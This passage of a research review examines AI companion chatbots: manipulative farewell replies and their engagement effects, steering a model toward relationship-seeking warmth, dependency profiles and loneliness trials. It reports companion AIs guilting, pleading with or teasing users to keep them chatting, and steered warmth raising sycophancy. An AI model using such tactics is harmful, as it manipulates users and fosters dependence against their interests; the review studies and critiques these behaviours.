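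| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Hinting at something to come | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
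| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The most common tactic in the audit, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, was among the least effective in the experiment. The most effective, "before you go, I want to say one more thing," is the source of the widely quoted claim that manipulative farewells increase engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, people sent three or four more messages and stayed for about a minute and a half instead of 16 seconds.

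Questionnaires helped explain why people stayed. The hint made them curious. The other tactics made some angry, and angry people wrote more without staying longer, often to correct the chatbot or tell it off. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra messages after any of the tactics. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued past the goodbye. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of people replied politely, including one who answered the chatbot's pleas with "You take care of yourself too".

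The comparison may exaggerate the effect of manipulation. The neutral reply, "Goodbye and take care", closed the conversation, while a hint or a question gave the user something to respond to. A friendly question such as "Are you doing anything nice tonight?" would probably also have brought a few more messages. Including such a question in the comparison would show how much of the effect came from ordinary politeness.

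Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. People who received the hint became more curious than those who received a neutral goodbye, but did not enjoy themselves more. This suggests that the hint can make people curious even when they have little relationship with the chatbot, although 15 minutes is hardly enough time to form one.

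The tactics also differed in how much they put people off. Grabbing the user's arm and pleading with them raised people's intention to quit by more than 20 points. The hint did not raise it, although people who read the hint rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. De Freitas therefore slightly overstated the point when he told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation of this kind. He adds in his summary that curiosity is less effective at keeping people when they perceive an intent to manipulate.

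The hint therefore looks like the best tactic for a company, because it holds people longest and annoys them least. But these experiments measured a few extra minutes among paid participants, and intentions to quit a fictional app. Nobody followed actual users to see whether repeated hints kept them for months or drove them away. Someone attached to a companion may also react differently. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything".

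### When the companion seems to need help

In his paper on attachment and caregiving, De Freitas theorizes that needy characters might be hard to leave because people in close relationships want to give comfort as well as seek it. Psychologists attribute the desire to comfort someone in distress to a separate caregiving system. A companion that claims to be hurt by the user's departure engages this system as well as the user's attachment, so leaving means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to be in trouble.

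The idea that people will care for a machine is much older than language models. Karpas compares companions to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Owners knew it wasn't alive and looked after it anyway. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew the companion was a program but worried about what would happen to it if their conversations stopped. The user had not spoken to it in the day or so since the worry began.

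De Freitas also suggests that companions might replace human contact because caring for the AI may leave users with less care for other people. The usual explanation is that the AI satisfies the need for company or offers a way to avoid difficult people. He thinks older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially susceptible, along with adolescents, whose sensitivity to others develops faster than their self-control.

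His own farewell experiment gives this theory little direct support. The plea "Please don't leave, I need you!" kept people for less time than any other tactic and reduced their curiosity, and guilt did not explain why some of them stayed. But these people had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. If the theory is right, distress will hold people more strongly once they are attached. The experiment on longer conversations couldn't test that because it used the hint instead of a plea.

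Chen and Hiniker's interviews fit the theory better. The woman whose companion kept doubting her love came to think he might need companionship more than she did, because he could feel alive only when she talked to him. She also recognised that his unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat. We can't tell from her account how much she reassured him out of concern and how much out of fear of losing him.

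In the first of two tests De Freitas proposes, researchers would increase some users' attachment, for example through repeated, personalised conversations in which both sides confide, and then see whether a distressed goodbye delays those users more than it delays others. The test should also include the curiosity hint. If attachment increased the hint's effect just as much, that would suggest that attached users are slower to leave in general, and caregiving would add nothing to the explanation.

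In the second test, researchers would measure how responsible users feel for the companion, separately from how much comfort they seek in it. If De Freitas is right, feeling responsible should help explain why some users withdraw from other people, even after accounting for their attachment. A survey alone couldn't establish the cause, since someone who has already lost touch with friends may have more care to give a character. A more convincing study would randomly assign users to a companion that sometimes claims to be hurt or to one that is equally warm but never does, and follow both groups for several months.

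Some people may want a companion to look after because caring for someone can be satisfying. A widower who misses having someone to fuss over, for example, might choose a character who has bad days. De Freitas would keep the warmth and constant availability but remove simulated distress when the user says goodbye. The widower's character could still have bad days, but it wouldn't act distressed every time he said goodnight.

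## Does escalation make users dependent?

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks and varied how strongly its behaviour invited friendship. This is the best experiment so far on whether a chatbot's behaviour can make people dependent, although it did not escalate intimacy in stages.

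Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but people can want something they no longer like, as when a gambler who has stopped enjoying slot machines still drives to the arcade after work. Someone who keeps returning to a companion they no longer enjoy meets half of the definition of emotional dependence. The other half, that the companion crowds out other sources of support, needs separate evidence.

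### Setting a model's warmth

Kirk and colleagues controlled a chatbot's warmth with a steering vector rather than written instructions, which are unreliable in an experiment because users can talk the chatbot into behaving differently. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes long lists of numbers to the next. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to those at one layer to push the model's replies in a particular direction.

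To find the steering vector, the researchers built about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a cold, formal one. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. They applied it at layer 31 of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, by replacing the numbers at that layer, *h*, with *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the vector and λ sets the strength and direction of the steering.

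The multiplier λ controls how relationship-seeking the model is. At 0, the model behaves as usual. At +1, it jokes, claims feelings and experiences, and shows an interest in the relationship, while at −1 it is impersonal. The trials used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. In a check with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose and stayed almost as coherent. When simulated users asked it partway through a conversation to change its manner, it hardly changed, whereas models that relied on written instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale.

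However, the vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, though the trials used a slightly narrower range of multipliers. Participants with a warmer AI therefore probably had a more flattering one too, and the results don't distinguish the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder AI

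The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population on age, gender and race. Each was meant to have a five- to ten-minute conversation every weekday, always at the same multiplier. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK policy, and to talk to an AI that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the month.

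Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered follow-up questions about a month later. People were not randomly assigned to the longer or shorter study, so comparisons between the two are weaker than comparisons within either.

The measure of liking was how likeable and engaging participants rated the AI after each conversation. The main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how strongly participants agreed at the end of each week with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones. Where people gave repeated ratings, the figures are averages over the month.

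| Rating (0–100) | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the AI for problems, advice and information | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The steering was randomly assigned, so it caused these effects. They are fairly small, but they came from less than an hour of conversation a week with a model that had no face, backstory or level system.

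People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people growing to like the cold versions. People still found the warm versions more engaging at the end of the month, so they had not come to want something they disliked.

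Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all the settings, and somewhat faster at the warmer ones (p = 0.045). Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Some may have been as sad about the end of a paid daily routine as about losing the AI. But people can fail to notice a bond until it is about to end, so the last week was the most important time for Kirk and colleagues to measure distress.

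Meanwhile, people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, especially in the warm groups. Kirk and colleagues find this combination worrying, because excitement also fades in a good marriage but mutual understanding is supposed to grow. Their data fit that interpretation, though four weeks is a short time to judge a relationship.

### Saying goodbye to the experiment's AI

At the end of the trial, participants learned that the servers would shut down and chose whether to say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who finished immediately (66 points versus 36).

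The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. This implies that roughly 28% of people said goodbye to an AI they had only just met. Politeness probably explains much of this, but a month of contact seems to add another reason to say goodbye.

The test gives less support to the idea that warmth causes attachment. Goodbyes were most common at a moderately warm setting, but the coldest AI also received many, and the overall difference between warm and cold versions was not statistically significant. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest AI felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

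### Memory and wellbeing

Giving the AI a memory had little effect on most outcomes. Participants did notice it, rating the AI's memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 when it had none. But even when the AI remembered nothing, participants rated a warm version's memory 13 points higher than a cold version's. Limiting what a companion remembers may therefore reduce attachment less than one might expect, at least in the first month.

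Warm conversations put people in a slightly better mood than cold ones, by 2.5 points, but this benefit also shrank with repetition. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into scores for emotional and social health. After a month, the warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, neither statistically significant. The estimates are precise enough to make a large average benefit or harm unlikely over that period. There was also no sign that the warm AI was replacing contact with other people.

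The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed their feelings and personal lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. The policy group also scored a little higher than people who had only one conversation, while the personal group scored about the same as them. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the personal group missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed. This remains a guess because the comparison with the single-conversation group was not randomised.

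### The most attractive dose

Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth multiplier of +0.5 and were lower at +1, where the AI seemed to put people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. Since they tested only five settings, the true peak could be somewhat above or below +0.5.

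They also had another language model, GPT-4.1, score replies from 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025. On a ten-point scale, relationship-seeking behaviour rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model matched a steering multiplier of 0.28, which is closer to the most attractive dose than to no steering. Each model gave a single reply to each of 100 prompts, so the scores reflect how models behave at the start of a conversation, not over weeks. The data end in 2025 and don't cover this year's models.

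Kirk and colleagues suggest that companies may be causing this trend by training models on the preferences people express after brief interactions, when a warm manner is most appealing. Their trial shows that such ratings would overestimate how much people enjoy the same manner after a month.

### How many more people show signs of dependency?

Because averages can hide a minority who react differently, Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each participant, one for liking and one for separation distress, and grouped participants by whether each trend rose or fell.

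| Liking | Separation distress | Kirk and colleagues' description | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Aligned engagement | 45.2% |
| Falling | Rising | Dependency | 23.0% |
| Falling | Falling | Aligned disengagement | 18.1% |
| Rising | Falling | Satiation | 13.8% |

People in the largest group come to enjoy the AI more and miss it more, which looks like the start of an ordinary friendship. The second group has the dependency profile, in which people want the AI more but like it less.

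The number needed to harm, a measure from medicine, is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected. For this profile, the number was 23 for warm versus cold AI, which means about 4.3 more people in every 100 showed the profile with a warm AI.

Discussing emotional topics instead of policy also affected one more person in every 23. Kirk and colleagues found a larger difference when they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm AI to people who debated policy with a cold one. The first group had one more affected person in every 11, or about 9.1 more per 100. This comparison is the most relevant to companion apps, which usually combine warmth with personal talk.

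The paper's odds ratios imply that the share of people with the profile rose from roughly 21% to 25% in the first comparison and from roughly 18% to 27% in the last. The starting rates are as informative as the differences, because even among people who debated British policy with an unfriendly chatbot, almost a fifth counted as showing signs of dependency.

The profile should not be read as a clinical diagnosis. A clinician would want to know whether someone had tried and failed to stop, or was neglecting sleep, work or family. The profile records only the direction of two trends, so a participant whose enjoyment fell from 72 to 70 and whose sadness at the end of the week rose from 20 to 24 could qualify without having any trouble. "Harm" in the measure's name means only that one more person has the profile.

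The statistical tests were also one-sided, meaning they could only show that warm AI or emotional talk made the profile more common, not rarer. This is defensible when theory predicts a direction, but it makes a statistically significant result easier to get. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-values, from 0.025 to 0.05 for warm versus cold AI and from 0.002 to 0.004 for the combination. The first result would then be borderline, but the second would still be convincing.

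### Most people assigned a companion stop using it

A smaller trial with an actual companion app found little sign of habit formation. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

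The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, though not after three. The questions did not specify whose company people wanted, so this could mean that the chatbot encouraged them to socialise or that it left them wanting something it could not supply.

In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who responded (22%) said they had kept using the app for at least a while, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players (62%) who had kept playing. Only six Replika users were still chatting. Replika has levels and daily rewards, so these users had probably encountered some staged escalation, but most of them stopped using the app.

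This is good evidence against the idea that companion apps make almost anyone who tries them dependent. It is weaker evidence about people at risk, because the participants had not sought out a companion and the researchers had asked them not to tell it anything sensitive. Wordle is also a demanding comparison, since many people play it daily for years without causing concern.

Two other trials are consistent with this. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Mohit Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people used a general-purpose or companion chatbot for social and emotional conversation and 60 used AI as they normally would. Attachment rose in the first group, but dependency did not. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial of 296 first-year university students, who spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with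 a supportive AI called Sam or writing a daily sentence in a journal. Afterwards, the students paired with a person were the most likely to keep going, followed by Sam's users and then the journal writers.

### Choosing AI again

People may come to rely on AI for support by turning to it first, even if they don't use it compulsively. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI chose AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person.

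Shi and colleagues conclude that such choices are path-dependent, meaning that one experience makes the next choice of the same kind more likely. The effect is large, but most of it seems to come from the human conversation drawing people away from AI. The group sizes in their analysis imply that about 68% of the people who talked to the AI had preferred AI beforehand, so their preference hardly changed. Among those who talked to a person, the share preferring AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%.

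Their longer study is more worrying. Over 28 days of talking to ChatGPT, people's preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. This broadly fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that emotional topics increased reliance and interest in future AI companionship. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), Shi, Fang and two of the same colleagues argue that this kind of reliance often begins by accident, while someone is using a general-purpose chatbot for a task. A changed preference still falls well short of dependence, since a person may prefer to discuss a bad day at work with ChatGPT and see their friends as often as before.

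### What heavy use can and cannot show

The 28-day data came from a trial that Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT ran with OpenAI in 2025. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. They also randomly assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice.

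People who spent longer with the chatbot reported more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, and less contact with others. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a paper from the same project, reports that data from ChatGPT's ordinary users also showed more signs of dependence among very heavy users. Commentators often cite these results as proof that heavy use causes dependence.

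The trial's associations between heavy use and both loneliness and dependence were small, and they don't prove that heavy use caused either. The researchers set everyone the same daily minimum, and some people chose to go far beyond it. Someone whose partner had just left might talk to ChatGPT for an hour a night and score high for loneliness and dependence, all because of the break-up. Heavy use could still make things worse for that person, but there is no way to tell from this trial how much. Guingrich and Graziano point out that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the slight average fall in both loneliness and socialising over the month might have happened anyway.

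The same problem affects Kirk and colleagues' finding that people who felt more separation distress were also more likely to want AI companionship in future. They suggest that this could create a self-reinforcing cycle, but someone who is generally open to bonding with machines would score high on both questions. Observational research that follows companion users over time, such as *Living with AI Companions* (2026), has the same problem.

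Researchers could test directly whether heavy use causes dependence by randomly limiting some regular users to 20 minutes a day and not limiting others. If dependence fell more in the limited group, time with the chatbot would be at least part of the cause.

### Nobody has tested the stages

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, each person's AI had the same multiplier throughout. The model may have become more personal within a conversation, because their definition of relationship-seeking includes gradual self-disclosure. But it did not grow warmer from week to week or withhold anything for users to earn. The trial therefore shows the effect of a constant level of warmth, but not whether raising it in steps would have a larger effect.

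The study's results are consistent with either answer. People became used to constant warmth, so an app that added a little more each week might keep the experience fresh and sustain both liking and wanting. But an app that kept escalating would eventually pass the most attractive level and put people off.

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied how quickly a companion becomes intimate, or whether users must unlock that intimacy. The closest study is *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025). Participants had two conversations on different days, one about facts and one about emotions, with a chatbot that presented itself either as a companion who remembered them or as a stranger each time. People felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger when the emotional conversation came first, but that difference disappeared when the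 factual one came first, and people then enjoyed the familiar companion more. Some found the familiar chatbot intrusive unless it had built rapport through low-risk questions.

This suggests that starting gently can make a companion more welcome, as social penetration theory predicts. But two conversations are too few to measure dependence. An earlier experiment, *Dialoging Resonance* (2021), varied whether a chatbot disclosed facts, thoughts or feelings about itself, but not how quickly it moved from one to another.

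### A trial that could answer the question

A suitable trial would give everyone the same character and content, and vary only how users reach that content. In the invented app described earlier, a character starts using a pet name, then sends voice messages and finally becomes the user's girlfriend. Researchers could randomly assign adults who already want a companion to three versions of this app.

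| Version | When the stages open | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | All on the first day | Nothing |
| Points | When the user has earned enough | Chat regularly |
| Matched timetable | On the same days as for a partner in the points group | Nothing |

Level systems make users earn intimacy and also release it gradually, and the third version makes it possible to separate these effects. Each person in it is secretly matched with someone in the points group and receives every new stage when that person does, however little they chat themselves. If the points group becomes more dependent than the matched group, the cause is having to earn intimacy. If those two groups are equally dependent but more so than the open group, the cause is the gradual pace. If all three are equally dependent, staging adds nothing to the effect of the character's warmth, and regulators who ban levels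 would be banning the wrong feature.

The open group would spend more days with the girlfriend than the other groups, so the trial should continue for at least two months after those groups reach her. Researchers should pay participants for answering surveys but never for chatting, because paying them to chat would hide whether they would have come back on their own.

Researchers could measure liking after conversations and wanting on random evenings, to avoid relying on the sadness people feel when a study ends. They should also record time with friends and family, because emotional dependence includes crowding out other relationships. They could also offer participants money to give up the app for a week. Someone who finds the conversations dull but turns down $100 to stop is a much clearer case of wanting without liking than someone whose ratings moved by two points.

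The trial would need around 1,700 people in each group, or a little over 5,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 21 to 25 people per 100, about the size of the effect Kirk and colleagues found for warm versus cold AI. Because the trial would test whether a design can hurt people, researchers would also need to monitor participants for distress and let anyone leave without losing pay. A companion company could run the trial most easily, because it already has the users and can change the unlocking rules with a software update. Since the company would have a financial interest in the results, outside researchers would need to register the outcomes in advance and have the right to publish the results.

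## Are users better or worse off?

A companion AI may cheer someone up for an evening without making them less lonely by the end of the year. Most of the evidence of benefit comes from experiments on short-term effects. Studies that last for months are less encouraging, but their results are harder to interpret because they mostly follow people who chose to use chatbots.

### Fifteen minutes with a companion

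In an experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and three colleagues randomly assigned 601 online workers to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion built on GPT-3, chatting with another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with the AI after being told it was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness before and afterwards.

| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
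|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| AI posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as a stranger did, by a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. Its advantage over YouTube is less certain, because the groups were small and began at different levels of loneliness. The AI posing as a person produced the largest drop, but this result is the least reliable because the researchers kept only the 37% of that group who believed it was one. They also excluded about half of all recruits for failing a comprehension question, many apparently because its wording was confusing, but the results held when they included these people.

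In a longer experiment, people chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt. Among the 314 people who completed all seven chats, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after. Their scores after chatting were significantly below the control group's on four of the seven days.

The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day's chat. The control group averaged between 33 and 37 on the second, third and fifth days, so people who had talked to the companion the day before started at about the same level as people who had never used it. In his later review, De Freitas also concludes that the benefit was short-term and did not build up over the week. He attributes the benefit mainly to feeling heard, which Reis and Shaver's model of intimacy would predict.

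### What users credit it with

Many users report that a companion helps with loneliness. In the same paper, De Freitas and his colleagues used a language model to find mentions of loneliness in app reviews. Nearly a fifth of 14,440 Replika reviews mentioned it, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews. Of the Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness, 89% were positive, compared with 64% of the rest. One reviewer, whose girlfriend had just left, wrote, "Replika listens to me and we have conversations that feel relaxing and calming." The researchers point out that lonely people might give higher ratings, and disappointed users may have quit without writing a review.

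In a 2024 study cited by De Freitas, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% of them, about 30 people, reported that the app had helped prevent their suicide. Their accounts deserve to be taken seriously, and a companion that answers at 4 a.m. could plausibly get someone through a crisis. But nobody can know what these students would have done without the app, and a survey can't include anyone who died. Lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to other users' deaths. Neither the survey nor the lawsuits show whether companions prevent more suicides than they cause.

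AI companions may also benefit users outside the conversation. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness-oriented companion reported better wellbeing, less loneliness and a stronger connection to their university than students who weren't given one. The result may not apply to apps designed for romance rather than wellbeing.

### Following users for a year

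Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. Between 26% and 30% had recently used a chatbot for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

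People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. Those who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated four months later. If both links are causal, isolation and chatbot use could reinforce each other.

The evidence for the second link is weaker because it depends on a single question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected still turned to chatbots, but using chatbots did not predict a later loss of connection. They describe the analyses as exploratory and urge caution. They also tested one alternative explanation, that break-ups both drive people to chatbots and make them lonely. Break-ups were followed by a weaker sense of connection but not by more chatbot use.

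In *Living with AI Companions* (September 2026), Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult users of the companion platform Character.AI and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. People who still used chatbots intensively, confided in them or treated them as companions reported spending less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

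These links were small. A user whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.15 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a wellbeing loss of roughly 0.02 standard deviations through reduced contact, which no individual would notice. Neither the remaining link between chatbot use and wellbeing nor the direct link between use at the start and wellbeing a year later was statistically significant.

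The researchers interpret the results as support for displacement, meaning that time with chatbots replaces time with people. But they asked about time with people only in the second survey. Someone whose close friends had moved away might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to Character.AI more, which would look the same in the data. The sample also changed over the year. Heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for that. Fewer than 4% of the continuing users described their chatbot as a romantic or intimate partner, so the study is mainly about other kinds of companionship.

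Experiments lasting several weeks avoid most of these problems, and they have generally found no average effect on wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues found no effect on emotional or social health after a month with a warm AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* found none on loneliness or relationships after three weeks with Replika. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial MIT researchers ran with OpenAI, detected no significant effect of the assigned voice or type of conversation on loneliness or socialising. These results make a large, rapid effect on the average person unlikely, but they don't rule out slower effects, such as the fading of a friendship, which can take much longer than a month.

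### Comparing the chatbot with a classmate

A companion AI can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than talking to another person. In a two-week trial of 296 first-year students, covered by UBC News, only those who texted a randomly chosen classmate became less lonely. Chatting with Sam, a supportive AI, reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. The lead researcher, Ruo-Ning Li, had expected Sam and the classmate to help about equally.

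De Freitas objects that the students paired with a classmate had briefly met that classmate in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting could have given the classmate a head start, but it also reflects an advantage of human company, because a student can have lunch with a classmate and get to know their friends.

*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, the preprint of the trial, therefore gives a university a good reason to try pairing up its new students before it buys them a chatbot. It is less helpful to someone who is housebound, or awake at 3 a.m. with nobody to text, because their realistic alternative to a chatbot may be YouTube or nothing.

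### Paying ChatGPT users to stop

Researchers can also measure a chatbot's effect by taking it away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Those who complied received a bonus of $80 for 14 days or $5.71 for one day.

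The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations. The last row compares the groups two weeks after the trial, when people were free to use AI again.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Mood and broader psychological wellbeing | Not significant |
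| Time spent working | Not significant |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 |

Some people took their questions to other people instead, for example by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. About 42% of the comments from the two-week group described better social interactions, and about the same share described little or no change. Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but hours of daily use made no difference.

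This is good evidence that AI can crowd out some human contact, because the researchers decided at random who had to stop. But the effect was small, and participants knew which group they were in, so someone paid $80 to avoid AI may look for improvements or make an effort to go out. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), though the main result was similar when the researchers adjusted for this.

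The finding applies only partly to companion AI. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. Losing it gave them a practical reason to speak to someone. A person who loses an AI girlfriend loses a source of comfort and may grieve, so two weeks without it could make them lonelier. But the break could also free up far more of their evenings than giving up ChatGPT would. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities, and it excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, which probably ruled out many of the most attached users.

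Zhao and colleagues' method would work for studying companion AI, though. Researchers could randomly assign committed users to give up their companion for one day or two weeks, then record how they felt in the first few days and whom they spent time with by the end.

### Which users fare better?

Averages may hide the fact that some people benefit while others suffer. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) reanalysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, three-quarters of them with general-purpose chatbots. It used latent profile analysis, a statistical method, to group people who gave similar patterns of answers about how useful and enriching the AI was, how close and in tune with it they felt, and whether they thought it could have feelings.

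The five groups ranged from people who treated the AI as an object to people who had an intimate bond with it. Loneliness and relatedness are both on scales from 1 to 7. Relatedness is the sense of closeness and care that people got from using the AI.

| Sahandi and Banks' profile | Share of users | Loneliness | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 2.63 | 6.00 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 3.39 | 5.10 |
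| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 4.05 | 2.67 |

The most bonded users were the least lonely, which does not fit the assumption that an intimate relationship with an AI is a symptom of isolation. But there were only about 30 of them, and the survey measured them only once. The bond may have eased their loneliness, or people with a full social life may bond easily with chatbots too. The profiles accounted for only 4% of the variation in loneliness.

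They accounted for 34% of the variation in relatedness, which is less impressive than it looks because people who feel close to an AI will naturally say it makes them feel close. Still, that feeling is itself a benefit to an adult who values the relationship, even if the AI doesn't make them less lonely in general. Feeling close also didn't require a firm belief that the AI could feel. The intimate-bonded group averaged 3.94 out of 7 on that question, just below the midpoint.

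#### Isolated people

Isolated people, who have the most to gain from a companion, may also be the most at risk of harm. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, found that Character.AI users with few offline relationships were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and that such use was associated with lower wellbeing. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) presents this as a warning against relying on companions for emotional support. The headline is stronger than the evidence, since having few friends and low wellbeing could itself lead people to seek support from chatbots.

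*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large Japanese study with a contrasting result, in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among very lonely people. The two results can both be right, because having few friends is different from feeling lonely. A companion may help someone who feels lonely despite living with other people more than it helps someone who has nobody else.

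How much people use a companion seems to matter less than their circumstances. In a 2025 study, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Their model explained about half of the variation in loneliness, but chatbot use did not directly predict it. The factors they identified included neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions), the size of the person's social network and problematic use. They also sorted users into seven types, including "Well-Adjusted Moderate", "Socially Challenged Frequent" and "Fulfilled Dependent" users. As the last label suggests, someone can rely heavily on a companion and be satisfied with it.

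#### Anxiously attached people

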